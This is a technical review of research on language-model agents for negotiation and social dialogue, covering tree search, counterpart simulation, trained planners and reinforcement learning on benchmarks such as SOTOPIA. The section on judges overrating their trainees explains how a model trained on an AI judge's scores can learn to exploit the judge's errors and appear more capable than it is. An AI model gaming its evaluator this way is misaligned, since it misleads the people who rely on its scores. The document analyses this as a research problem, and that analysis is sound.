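Go programs have long looked ahead in this way using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of moves and explores the promising ones more. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) applied it to conversation without training any model. Its method, GDP-Zero, tries to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. Each move is a kind of message, such as proposing a donation, and ChatGPT writes both sides of the simulated conversation.

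At each point in the search, GDP-Zero explores the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c × √(total tries at this point) / (1 + tries of this move),

where c sets how much to explore. With c = 1 and 16 tries in total, a move tried 15 times gets a bonus of 4/16, or 0.25, while a move tried once gets 4/2, or 2. To evaluate an imagined conversation, GDP-Zero adds a question about donating and has ChatGPT answer ten times as the listener. It converts the answers to a score between −1 (refusal) and 1 (donation).

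One unlikely simulated reply can distort the search's estimates for everything that follows it. GDP-Zero therefore organises its tree by sequences of moves and keeps up to three versions of the dialogue for each sequence, so that it averages over several possible reactions. Yu and colleagues found that this "open-loop" design contributed more to persuasiveness than any other part they tested.

The gains required a lot of computation. With 5 simulations per reply, ChatGPT as judge preferred GDP-Zero's replies to ordinary ChatGPT replies 50.7% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. With 50 simulations, this rose to 59.3%, but the running time increased from 18 seconds to 740. In a small human trial using 10 simulations, participants rated GDP-Zero more convincing than plain ChatGPT (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5) and less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). The average donation probability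 was 0.79 against 0.73, a difference that chance could easily produce with 40 and 35 participants.

Simulating only the next step can also help. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had one model draft an action and another predict the next step, including how the counterpart might interpret it. The first model then revised its draft. On SOTOPIA's hard subset, this raised goal scores for most pairs of models, by up to 18%, but left some unchanged or worse. GPT-4.1 was a much better negotiator than Llama 4 (6.04 against 4.52), yet their predictions were about equally useful to other models. This suggests that predicting a conversation and conducting one are partly separate skills.

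### Playing each reply to the end

Liu and colleagues look much further ahead but at fewer options. Their method plays every candidate to the end of the episode, where the rules of the game give an exact payoff. The design adapts fictitious play, a learning rule from game theory in which a player responds to the counterpart's average past behaviour. At each of its turns, the agent goes through these steps:

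1. A second model reads the rules, the earlier episodes and the current conversation, and summarises how the counterpart tends to behave.
2. This model then imitates the counterpart. It doesn't know the real counterpart's private cost or budget. When it is unsure how the counterpart would react, its prompt tells it to assume the best outcome for the agent.
3. The agent's own model reviews the history, brainstorms five distinct strategies and writes a candidate move for each.
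4. For each candidate, the agent's model and the imitator play out the rest of the negotiation until they reach a deal, a rejection or the turn limit.
5. The agent sends the candidate with the highest simulated payoff. Once the real counterpart has answered, the process starts again.

Here is an invented example for the seller with a cost of 43 and an offer of 50 on the table:

| Strategy | Candidate move | Simulated ending | Payoff |
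|---|---|---|---|
| Hold firm | Ask for 62 | Buyer walks away | 0 |
| Stress quality | Ask for 60 and justify it | Deal at 54 | 11 |
| Tit-for-tat | Ask for 58 and offer to match concessions | Deal at 55 | 12 |
| Fair split | Propose 53 | Deal at 52 | 9 |
| Close quickly | Accept 50 | Deal at 50 | 7 |

The agent would send the tit-for-tat message, which earns 3 more than the fair split. A judge reading the five messages might well have preferred the fair split, which sounds more reasonable.

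The instruction to be optimistic makes sense when the same parties meet repeatedly. If the imitator wrongly predicts that the buyer will accept a bold price, the agent tries it, the buyer refuses, and the refusal becomes part of the history that the imitator uses next time. In a one-off negotiation, the error can't be corrected this way, so the optimism only biases the estimates. Choosing the highest of five uncertain estimates adds to this bias, because the chosen reply is often one whose simulation happened to go unusually well. The simulated payoffs are therefore more useful for ranking replies than for forecasting what the agent will earn.

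### How much a poor imitation can cost

Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far errors in the imitation can distort the simulated payoff. Let εₕ be the imitator's error at turn h. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the imitator and the real counterpart give to any set of possible replies, taken at the point in the conversation where the difference is greatest. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the agent is choosing at turn h, then for any way the agent might play,

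|expected payoff against the imitator − expected payoff against the real counterpart| ≤ εₕ₊₁ + εₕ₊₃ + …,

with one term for each turn the counterpart has left. The errors add up but don't multiply. In a ten-turn episode the counterpart has five turns, so an error of 0.02 at each of them can shift the expected payoff by at most 0.10, or 2 points out of the 20 at stake in the buyer-seller game.

A second result concerns an agent that plays perfectly against the imitator and then meets the real counterpart. According to the paper, the agent's payoff falls short of the best possible by at most the sum of the imitator's errors. This limit should be twice as large. Suppose the real buyer accepts offer A with probability 0.60 and offer B with probability 0.40, while the imitator accepts them with probabilities 0.49 and 0.51. Each probability is off by 0.11. If acceptance is worth 1, the agent picks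 B and loses 0.20 on average, which is more than the paper's limit of 0.11 but within the corrected limit of 0.22. The loss is still at most proportional to the errors, so the main conclusion holds.

In practice, the limit is not very informative about any particular system. Differences in wording count as errors, so an imitator that makes the same offers as the real counterpart in different words could have an error close to 1. The result about losses also assumes perfect play against the imitator, whereas the method picks the best of five drafts. The mathematics does support the general idea that a better imitation gives a more reliable ranking, and that mistakes do not compound over a long conversation.

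### Gains by model and role

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the buyer-seller and resource exchange games, with agents that used Claude-Sonnet-4, Qwen3 and Llama-3.3. The table shows the gain over the same model answering normally, averaged over ten runs. The paper doesn't label the units, so the figures are best compared within a column for the same model.

| Model and method | Buyer | Seller | Exchange, moving first | Exchange, moving second |
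|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | | | | |
| Longer thinking | +2.02 | −1.47 | +27.45 | −0.71 |
| Judge picks the reply | +0.68 | +2.06 | +20.69 | +1.56 |
| Simulation in one chain of thought | +0.04 | +1.36 | +16.76 | −11.15 |
| Simulation with independent drafts | −1.16 | +2.78 | +28.00 | +0.19 |
| Full method | +3.02 | +2.80 | +30.65 | +1.92 |
| **Qwen** | | | | |
| Longer thinking | −0.42 | +11.18 | −7.17 | +16.89 |
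| Judge picks the reply | +4.06 | +18.10 | −0.05 | +24.66 |
| Simulation in one chain of thought | +2.58 | +11.12 | −4.54 | +9.17 |
| Simulation with independent drafts | +1.60 | +11.62 | +1.95 | +26.14 |
| Full method | +10.04 | +18.54 | +8.95 | +29.65 |
| **Llama** | | | | |
| Judge picks the reply | −1.82 | +10.64 | −3.84 | +9.55 |
| Simulation in one chain of thought | +0.30 | +5.28 | −16.26 | +10.34 |
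| Simulation with independent drafts | −1.78 | −1.28 | +5.95 | +7.92 |
| Full method | +4.80 | +14.74 | +13.27 | +6.08 |

The full method had the highest average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and role. The exception was Llama moving second in resource exchange, where the full method came last of the four. The margins of error there are about 5 or 6 points, so the order could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an advantage. Some of the wins are very small. As a seller, Claude gained 2.80 with the full method and 2.78 with independent drafts.

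Longer thinking alone was unreliable. It made results worse in four of the eight cases, although only Qwen's drop of 7.17 exceeded its margin of error. It worked well in other cases. When Claude moved first in resource exchange, longer thinking alone produced most of the full method's gain. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 games and over 30 models, also found that extra computation during use does not reliably improve bargaining.

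Letting a judge pick the reply worked better than the argument against it suggests, coming within one point of the full method in three of the 12 cases. But it was much less dependable than the full method. With Llama, it lowered the buyer's result and, in resource exchange, the first mover's result, while the full method raised both.

Most models needed only a few candidates. In a separate test, Gemini's gain rose from 4.27 with two candidates to 12.13 with four, then stayed between 11.60 and 12.93 with six to ten. Llama's gain kept rising for longer, from 8.82 with four to 13.33 with six. Each added candidate requires another simulated negotiation, and so more model calls.

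Liu and colleagues also found that the two sides' combined value in resource exchange was highest when both used the method.

### Brainstorming and separate simulation

The rows for independent drafts show what simulation achieves without brainstorming. In that version the model writes five replies to the same prompt, so they tend to resemble each other. If all five propose a price near 52, choosing between them makes little difference, even with a perfect simulation. Brainstorming produced messages that differed more in meaning and proposed a wider range of prices. It beat independent drafts in 11 of the 12 cases, by up to 16 points when Llama was the seller. In three cases, simulation with independent drafts did worse than using no method. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having better options to simulate.

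The model can also carry out the whole procedure in a single long answer, where it brainstorms, simulates both sides of each negotiation and reports the payoffs. Liu and colleagues describe this version as often second best, and it did come second in five of six cases when they tested Gemini against other models. In the table above, however, it came second only once and did worse than the ordinary model in three cases, by as much as 16.26.

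The results don't show why separate simulation works better. One plausible reason is that a model writing both parts has access to its own plan and can make the imagined counterpart go along with it. The separate imitator is given only the rules and the conversation, so it has to respond to what the agent actually wrote. Gemini may be better than the other models at keeping the two parts separate.

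### Knowing what the counterpart wants

Simulation relies on the assumption that understanding the counterpart better leads to better decisions. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption directly in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty. Each side had private weights for the terms. In some conditions, the prompt also gave the buyer, the seller or both a ranked list of what the other side cared about. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations per condition.

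| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

A result of 0 is as bad as walking away, and 1 is the party's ideal contract. Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's result by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The seller's loss is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be chance, but the buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error. Telling the buyer what the seller wanted made little difference to either side.

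The agents did take in the information. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers had correctly named more than 70% of the seller's top priorities in their reasoning. This was a fairly easy test because the priorities were in their prompt, but agents who weren't given the priorities also did better than chance.

Cosentino and colleagues found that when an agent moved its offer towards something it believed the counterpart wanted, the terms the agent cared about most stayed about the same or got worse, on average, in the same offer. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got a price within $1,000 of what other sellers got. The final price was much more closely related to the first price anyone mentioned than to how much either side cared about price.

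This measure would miss the benefit of a concession that the counterpart reciprocates a turn later. But if that happened regularly, informed agents should have finished with better contracts, and they didn't.

Making the agent state a trade before each offer, naming what it will give and what it wants in return, did not help when both sides were informed. The share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the contracts came no closer to being efficient. Each proposed trade made sense on its own, but the two sides' proposals interfered with each other.

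Results on SOTOPIA give some support to the same distinction. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025), an agent that kept updating uncertain estimates of its partner's intentions did better overall than one that had perfect information about them but followed a fixed course.

### Whether simulation closes the gap

Simulation addresses the fault that Cosentino and colleagues identified, which is that their agents made concessions to please the counterpart. An agent that ranks its moves by simulated payoff has a reason to avoid a concession that gains nothing in return, because the simulated negotiation ends with a worse contract. Cosentino and colleagues suggest explicit search over sequences of offers as a way forward.

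The most relevant evidence from Liu and colleagues comes from games between their simulation method and an opponent that estimates the other side's private cost or budget and adds the estimate to its prompt, without simulating anything. The simulation method consistently did better, so working out what would follow from each move helped more than having the estimate.

The buyer-seller game settles only a price and resource exchange involves two goods, whereas the car contract has ten terms. Five candidates can cover the main options in the two simpler games but only a tiny fraction of the possible car contracts. The simulations also use the ordinary model to play the agent's later turns. If that model gives things away for nothing, it will do so in every simulated future. At each turn the method can correct only the agent's next move, so it never compares complete plans in which the agent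 negotiates well throughout. Neither group tested simulation on the car negotiation, so the objection is only partly answered.

A more specialised search has worked on three issues at once. The agent in Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, divides food, water and firewood with another camper. It asks what the counterpart values, then uses a solver, a program that finds the best option under given constraints, to look for offers that maximise

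own score + (1 − λ) × the counterpart's estimated score,

with a cap on its own score. The agent sets λ near 0.9 if the counterpart has become greedier, which makes the offers more selfish, and near 0.3 if it has become more generous. A simulated partner then estimates how acceptable each of the best offers would be.

When the two sides reached a deal, the search raised the agent's average score from 20.75 to 24.31. But the agent also walked away from 16% of negotiations instead of 4%. Counting those, its average rose only from 20.12 to 21.22, while the counterpart's fell from 16.36 to 12.98. Against a partner prompted to be greedy, 85% of negotiations ended without a deal. The search used knowledge of preferences to improve the agent's result, but it lowered the two sides' combined score.

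For the numerical part of a negotiation, a dedicated program may work better than more language-model reasoning. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which agents exchanged only price offers. Nine language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest specialised programs and won none. The simulation did not test persuasion or trust, but its results support ASTRA's division of labour, in which a solver finds the offers and the language model writes the messages.

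All of these simulations also depend on how closely a language model can imitate the other party. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the other parties were language models, which are probably easier for a model to imitate than people are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated customers with 451 real people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely pushed back when the service agent made a mistake. They made the agent look more successful than it was with people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

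A negotiating agent with an imitator like that would predict that people will accept offers they would actually refuse, and the instruction to be optimistic would make this worse. A record of earlier negotiations with the same person should help, since the simulated customers had no such record to learn from. Liu and colleagues found that their imitator ranked candidates more accurately as the history grew. At a first meeting, with no history, the agent has to rely on the model's general assumptions about how people negotiate.

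## Training a small planner that steers a frozen model

Simulation requires a new search at every turn. A planner does most of this work in advance by learning from practice conversations which strategy to use when. It is usually smaller than the frozen model that writes the replies. The planners below differ mainly in what they send to that model, which can be an item from a list, a set of numbers or a sentence.

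### PPDPP: choosing from a fixed list

*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses RoBERTa-large as the planner, a text-classification model with about 355 million weights, much smaller than most of the models such planners steer. The method, PPDPP, reads the conversation and picks one of 11 strategies for haggling over second-hand goods, 8 for emotional support or 5 for teaching Italian. It then adds the strategy's ready-made instruction, such as "Please propose a new price or a new price range", to the frozen model's prompt. ALSO uses the same kind of list but learns to choose from it during the conversation.

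The planner first learns to imitate the strategies people used in labelled conversations. It then practises in 1,000 conversations of up to eight turns, in which ChatGPT plays both sides. Another copy of ChatGPT gives ten answers to a multiple-choice question about progress towards the goal, and their average score is the reward. Each turn that doesn't finish the conversation subtracts 0.1 from the credit for the strategy used on that turn and for those used before it. If the conversation succeeds on the fourth turn with a reward of 1, the strategy used on that turn gets a credit of 1, and the opening strategy gets 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7. The higher the credit, the more training raises the chance of choosing that strategy again.

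| Version | Deals reached | Bargaining result | Emotional support success | Tutoring success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 38% | 0.16 | 77% | 69% |
| Planner, imitation only | 66% | 0.23 | 73% | 80% |
| Planner, reinforcement only | 62% | 0.34 | 84% | 82% |
| Planner, both | 61% | 0.34 | 85% | 84% |

In the bargaining task, the planner helps the buyer, and results run from 0 (no deal, or a deal at the seller's asking price) to 1 (a deal at the buyer's target price). Dividing the result by the share of deals gives the average among completed deals, which is 0.41 for ChatGPT alone, 0.34 after imitation and 0.55 after imitation and reinforcement learning. Imitation produced more deals but at worse prices for the buyer, and reinforcement learning then improved the prices. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) found much the same with a newer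 trained policy. Reinforcement learning raised the policy's price score from 0.531 to 0.581 and barely changed the share of deals. Its bargaining result then matched that of the best GPT-5.5 baseline.

PPDPP's gain in tutoring is 17 extra successes in 113 exercises, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain in emotional support is only 10 in 130, about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be. ChatGPT also played the users and judged success in both training and testing, so the planner may have learned what works on ChatGPT rather than on people. Human ratings provide some independent evidence. In emotional support, raters preferred PPDPP overall to a method that asks another model for expert advice, by 34% to 24%. They found its suggestions more helpful (52% to 12%) but its comforting worse (14% to 27%), as one might expect from a planner rewarded for solving the problem quickly.

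### Dialogue Action Tokens: steering with numbers

A strategy doesn't have to be in words. A language model converts each token it reads into a long list of numbers, and a planner can supply such lists directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Action Tokens*, did this with Llama-2-7B-chat as the writer. At each turn of their method, DAT:

1. The frozen writer reads the conversation and condenses it into 4,096 numbers.
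2. The planner, a small neural network, turns these into 64 numbers.
3. A fixed table expands the 64 numbers into 8,192, enough for two tokens.
4. The writer gets these two artificial tokens in front of its prompt and writes the reply.

The table has about 524,000 entries, while the frozen model has seven billion weights. Reducing the choice to 64 numbers makes reinforcement learning manageable because the planner searches a much smaller space than the space of all possible sentences.

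Training starts with "self-cloning", which adjusts the planner and the table until the steered model writes as it would without steering. Li and colleagues then froze the table, added random variation to the planner's 64 numbers and recorded 10,000 short conversations, which GPT-3.5 scored. The planner learned from these records which numbers tended to lead to higher scores. This last step took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to collect the conversations.

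DAT raised the Overall score on SOTOPIA from 3.24 to 3.59 when the partner was also Llama-2. With Llama-3-8B, a partner not used in training, the score rose from 3.25 to 3.73. Each score has a standard error of about 0.14, so the second gain is fairly convincing and the first is less so. DAT's lead of 0.06 over GPT-4 with the Llama-2 partner could easily be due to chance. The conversations stopped after three rounds, well short of SOTOPIA's usual limit.

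One published example is a reason to be careful with the scores. Two roommates, Isabelle and Donovan, must divide three books, two hats and a ball. Without DAT, Donovan is dismissive and wants a simple even split. With DAT, he discusses the items' value, and the two agree on how many points each item is worth. Li and colleagues present this agreement as better for both, but the conversation ends before the roommates divide any of the items.

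### EPO: strategies in free text

*EPO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model, Llama3-8B, as the planner. With eight billion weights, it is small only in comparison with writers such as GPT-4o. The planner reads the conversation and writes a strategy of up to ten words, such as advice to win sympathy with a personal story. The writer sees this advice but can ignore it.

GPT-4-Turbo generated the first practice conversations, in scenarios that don't overlap with the SOTOPIA test. After each conversation, GPT-4o used the transcript and the final goal score to mark the strategies it judged most important. Marked strategies get a 1 and the others get a 0. Each strategy's credit is its own mark plus all later marks, discounted by 1% for each turn of delay, divided by the largest such total in that conversation.

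If the marks over five turns are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, the credits are 0.99, 1, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. The opening strategy gets almost full credit, although GPT-4o didn't mark it, because both marked strategies came later. The highest credit is always 1 in a conversation with at least one mark, however badly the conversation went. The final score affects the credits only by influencing GPT-4o's marks.

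After this training, the planner advised both sides in new conversations, which supplied data for another round. The gains shrank after the fifth round. The table shows SOTOPIA goal scores with two writers.

| Planner | GPT-4o, all scenarios | GPT-4o, hard | Llama3.1-70B, all scenarios | Llama3.1-70B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.16 | 6.27 | 7.48 | 4.98 |
| Llama3-8B, untrained | 8.11 | 6.50 | 8.04 | 5.88 |
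| After imitation | 8.28 | 6.76 | 8.29 | 6.96 |
| After reinforcement learning | 8.58 | 7.20 | 8.35 | 7.07 |
| After self-play as well | 8.84 | 7.78 | 8.53 | 7.48 |

These are large gains in goal score, though each comes from a single run. With GPT-4o on the hard subset, the Overall score rose much less, from 3.42 to 3.58. Both characters had the planner in these runs. When Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the trained planner to only one GPT-4o character, that character reached its goal less fully than its partner did, especially in competitive scenarios. They suggest that the partner could exploit strategies revealed in the character's messages. As with ALSO, the gains in the table don't show how much one side would gain if only it had the planner.

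Liu and colleagues (2025) also retested the two earlier planners. They trained DAT on separate scenarios and used Llama3.1-70B as the writer. The Overall score rose from 3.37 to 3.56 across all scenarios but only from 2.49 to 2.52 on the hard ones. PPDPP slightly lowered GPT-4o's goal scores. However, its list in this test contained only "none", "speak", "non-verbal communication", "action" and "leave". These are types of move rather than strategies, so the result is weak evidence of how a well-written list would perform.

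### Why a frozen writer stays fluent

Reinforcement learning on the weights of the model that writes the text makes high-scoring wording more likely, whether or not a person would write it. This problem was known by 2017, when *Deal or No Deal?* trained negotiating agents to maximise their goals and left it to future work to make their language more varied without "diverging from human language".

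A planner with a fixed list can't cause this kind of damage. At any point in a conversation with 11 strategies available, the chance of a particular reply is

P(strategy 1) × P(reply given instruction 1) + … + P(strategy 11) × P(reply given instruction 11).

Training changes only how likely the planner is to choose each strategy. The frozen model determines how likely a given reply is under each instruction. If a garbled reply has at most a 0.1% chance under every instruction, training the planner can't raise its overall chance above 0.1%, whatever the reward.

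The protection is weaker when the planner sends numbers, because the numbers needn't correspond to any instruction a person could write. Li and colleagues found in early tests that using more than two artificial tokens could make the language worse. Placing the tokens in the middle of the prompt instead of at the start cut the self-cloned model's score from 3.24 to 1.67. A planner that writes free text can also start to produce strange advice, but the frozen model doesn't have to follow it.

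### What a planner cannot add

The formula also shows the main limit, which is that choosing a better instruction won't help if the writer can't produce a good reply under any instruction. Liu and colleagues (2025) ran into this on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. On familiar types of task, the frozen Llama3-8B completed 4.3% on its own and 12.1% with a planner trained by imitation, compared with 61.4% after its own weights were fine-tuned by imitation. Even GPT-4o reached only 45.9% with the planner.

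A planner can give a frozen model information it lacks, if that information can be put into words. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write advice for frozen ones, mostly on non-social tasks. The advice raised GPT-4o mini's score on translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, from 33.1 to 45.8, compared with 51.6 for human experts. A trained advisor made no significant difference on ordinary maths problems, which the frozen model already handled well.

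A fixed list restricts the planner further. PPDPP can select "propose a new price" but can't specify the price, so the outcome still depends on how the writer bargains. Deng and colleagues found that two open models, Vicuna and Llama-2, got better results for the buyer than ChatGPT did but reached fewer deals. Free-text instructions can include the missing detail, such as "offer $85 and hold firm."

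### Retraining, and moving to another writer

PPDPP can handle a new item for sale without retraining, but Deng and colleagues trained a separate planner for each of their three tasks. Adding a strategy also requires retraining, because the planner has one output for each strategy on its list. EPO's planner can write a strategy that nobody listed in advance, though it may still produce poor strategies in situations unlike those it was trained on.

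Whether a trained planner can be reused with a different frozen model depends on what it sends. DAT reads and supplies the internal numbers of one particular model, so a new model normally needs a new planner. DAT also can't steer models such as GPT-4o, whose internals users can't access. PPDPP sends instructions that any model could use, but Deng and colleagues trained a new planner with each model they tested. Their results show that the method works with several models, but not that a planner trained with one would work with another.

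EPO provides the best evidence on social tasks. Its planner learned from conversations written by GPT-4-Turbo and then improved both GPT-4o and Llama3.1-70B without retraining. Asawa and colleagues found that planners can also help new models on other kinds of task, but by very different amounts. An advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini on tax calculations raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%. The Kalamang advisor added 12.7 points to GPT-4o mini's score but only 1.6 to that of GPT-5, which had already learned most of what the advisor offered. Advice on matching readers' preferred review lengths also worked less well with GPT-5, because the advisor had tailored it to GPT-4o mini. A planner therefore needs to be tested again when it is used with a stronger model, even if it runs without changes.

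### A 2026 method that trains the writer too

*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* keeps planning and writing as separate steps, but fine-tunes one Qwen2.5-7B model to do both instead of using a frozen writer. The model first reasons about the situation and writes a strategy with an objective for the turn. It then writes the reply with the strategy, but not the reasoning, in its context.

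A judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewards a strategy for its predicted outcome, its completeness and the progress made by a reply based on it. To train the reply step, the model drafts eight replies based on the same strategy. If the variance of the judge's goal scores for these replies is above 0.3, the reward depends on progress towards the goal. Otherwise it depends on how well each reply follows the strategy, since small differences in score may be noise. In a check on 50 conversations, changes as trivial as an added space produced score variances of up to 0.6. Because the model that writes the replies isn't frozen, the method also needs penalties for repeating its previous message and for drifting too far from the original model.

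The table compares the method with the three planners on SOTOPIA, with Qwen2.5-7B as the writer and GPT-4o as the partner.

| Method | Writer | Goal, all scenarios | Goal, hard | Overall, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | Frozen | 6.71 | 5.90 | 2.90 |
| PPDPP | Frozen | 8.07 | 6.76 | 3.35 |
| DAT | Frozen | 8.11 | 6.78 | 3.36 |
| EPO | Frozen | 8.41 | 6.81 | 3.51 |
| 2026 method, imitation only | Trained | 8.27 | 7.11 | 3.52 |
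| 2026 method, full | Trained | 8.78 | 7.65 | 3.71 |

The full method beats the best planner by 0.84 on hard goals. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because the variance threshold of 0.3 was the value that scored best on those same goals.

The planners' scores are identical to those in Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, a study of whole-model training, so they aren't new evidence either. That study shows that the planners' gains depend heavily on the set-up. When Qwen played both characters, its goal score across all scenarios was 7.91 without a planner and between 7.97 and 8.09 with one. With Llama3.1-8B as the writer and GPT-4o as the partner, PPDPP and DAT added about 0.1, while EPO added 0.7. Much of the improvement in the table therefore reflects Qwen's unusually low starting score with GPT-4o.

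The 2026 experiments also tested reinforcement learning on each step separately. Training only the strategy step raised the hard-goal score from 7.11 after imitation to 7.45, while training only the reply step raised it to 7.20. Better planning seems to account for more of the gain than better wording. But the two steps share the same weights, so training the strategy step also changed how the model writes replies. A planner working with a frozen Qwen might gain less.

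## Training the model's weights on social interaction

Fine-tuning the model that writes the replies can make it produce replies that no planner could get from it while its weights were frozen, but it also removes the protection that frozen weights give against strange language. The full procedure has four stages: collect conversations, train the model to imitate the good ones, work out which turns contributed to success, and train it further on new conversations of its own.

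### Collecting conversations and imitating the best

SOTOPIA-π, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, is an early version of the first two stages. GPT-4 wrote 100 social tasks for each round of training, and ten pairs of characters played out each one. None of these tasks appeared in the later tests. Wang and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B to imitate the conversations that GPT-4 rated best. They kept a set proportion of the conversations rather than using a fixed cut-off score, which had worked poorly in early trials because some tasks are much harder than others.

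The table shows GPT-4's ratings across all SOTOPIA scenarios, with GPT-3.5 as the counterpart.

| Model | Goal | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 5.07 | 2.33 |
| After imitating its own best conversations | 5.83 | 2.57 |
| After imitating GPT-4's conversations | 7.27 | 3.41 |
| After GPT-4's, then its own | 7.62 | 3.44 |
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 3.31 |

Most of the improvement came from GPT-4's conversations. Training a model on a filtered set of its own conversations can make its better behaviour more frequent, but can't teach it behaviour it never produces. Training on both lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, only slightly, from 49.2 to 48.6. Training only on its own conversations lowered the score to 43.5.

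### Why the judge overrates its own trainees

Human raters scored the trained model, which has seven billion weights, below GPT-4 on the hard scenarios, although the last two rows suggest that it had caught up. They gave the trained model 4.29 for goal completion and GPT-4 5.25, while GPT-4 gave the trained model 5.71 and itself 5.89. GPT-4 therefore overrated both, but the trained model by more than twice as much (1.42 points against 0.64).

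A model trained on a judge's scores is likely to learn the judge's mistakes, because each score reflects both what happened in the conversation and the judge's errors. Suppose a judge gives too much credit to characters who finish by celebrating a great agreement, whether or not they reached one. Conversations with that ending are more likely to be selected for training, so the model learns to write it. If the same judge scores the test, it will overrate those endings again, and the model will appear more socially skilled than it is.

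Human raters still scored the trained model 0.91 higher Overall than untrained Mistral on the hard scenarios, with the largest gains in believability (2.05) and relationship (1.91). But comparing it with a model that never trained on the judge's scores requires human raters or a result that a program can check.

### Giving credit to the right turns

Imitation learning trains the model to copy every turn of a chosen conversation, including the bad ones. Suppose a seller insults the buyer on turn 3, apologises on turn 5 and ends with a goal score of 8. The model learns the insult as well as the apology. Reinforcement learning with a single final reward has the same problem, because a reward of 8 makes both turns more likely.

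SDPO (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) handles this with preference training on segments of a conversation. It starts from a conversation that went badly and finds the turn where the trouble began. The model then replays the conversation several times from just before that turn. SDPO takes the part of the best replay that made the difference and pairs it with a segment of the same length from the original. Training reduces

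−log σ(β × [G − B]),

where G is how much training has raised the log-probability of the good segment, B is the same for the bad one, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). At the start G and B are both 0, so the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, raising G to 5 and lowering B to −5 cuts the loss to 0.31. The turns before the mistake don't affect the result, though every turn within a segment still gets the same treatment.

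*Sotopia-RL* goes down to single messages. A model such as GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and gives each message a share of the credit, from 0 to 1. The message's reward is

final score × share of the credit.

If the final score is 8, a message with a share of 0.9 gets a reward of 7.2, and one with a share of 0.2 gets 1.6. The method calculates rewards the same way for other SOTOPIA dimensions, because a message that builds trust may help with the goal only later. It then rescales the rewards on each dimension so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and takes a weighted average. Relationship and knowledge were the most useful dimensions to add.

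The rescaling may undo part of the design. The published formula leaves unclear whether the lowest and highest rewards come from one conversation or from the whole data set. If they come from one conversation, the conversation's final score cancels out. Shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0, 0.43 and 1 whether the conversation scored 8 or 3, so the best message of a failed conversation would get the same reward as the best message of a successful one.

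GPT-4o assigns credit with hindsight, which isn't available while a conversation is under way. *Sotopia-RL* therefore trains a reward model to predict each message's reward from the conversation up to that point. The agent first learns to imitate GPT conversations. It then drafts several replies at the same point, and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The trained agent reached goal scores of 7.17 on the hard scenarios and 8.31 on all of them. During the GRPO stage, however, the agent gets no feedback on what its replies lead to. If it develops a tactic that was rare in the original conversations, the reward model has little basis for predicting how well that tactic will work.

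Some turns also need more thought than others. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), who also retested the three planners, train a model to decide how much to reason before each reply. Their method, AMPO, has four modes: answer at once, consider the counterpart's intentions first, plan a strategy, or imagine how several strategies would turn out. The model drafts replies in different modes, and training compares both the rewards of individual replies and the average reward of each mode. When modes do equally well, training favours shorter reasoning. AMPO scored 7% higher than ordinary GRPO, and its reasoning was about a third shorter.

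### SocialRL: learning from whole conversations

*SocialRL* trains on complete conversations, usually of 10 to 20 turns, and gives a reward after every turn as well as at the end. It works as follows:

1. The model talks to a counterpart, with four conversations for each scenario.
2. After each of the model's turns, a reward model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six dimensions and marks them. The score on a dimension is the share of criteria that the turn meets.
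3. The reward model decides whether the conversation is in its early, middle or late stage and sets the weights of the six scores to match.
4. The turn's reward is 0.3 times the weighted average. The last turn also gets a reward for the final outcome.
5. A value network predicts how much reward is still to come from each point in the conversation. Training makes turns that did better than predicted more likely.

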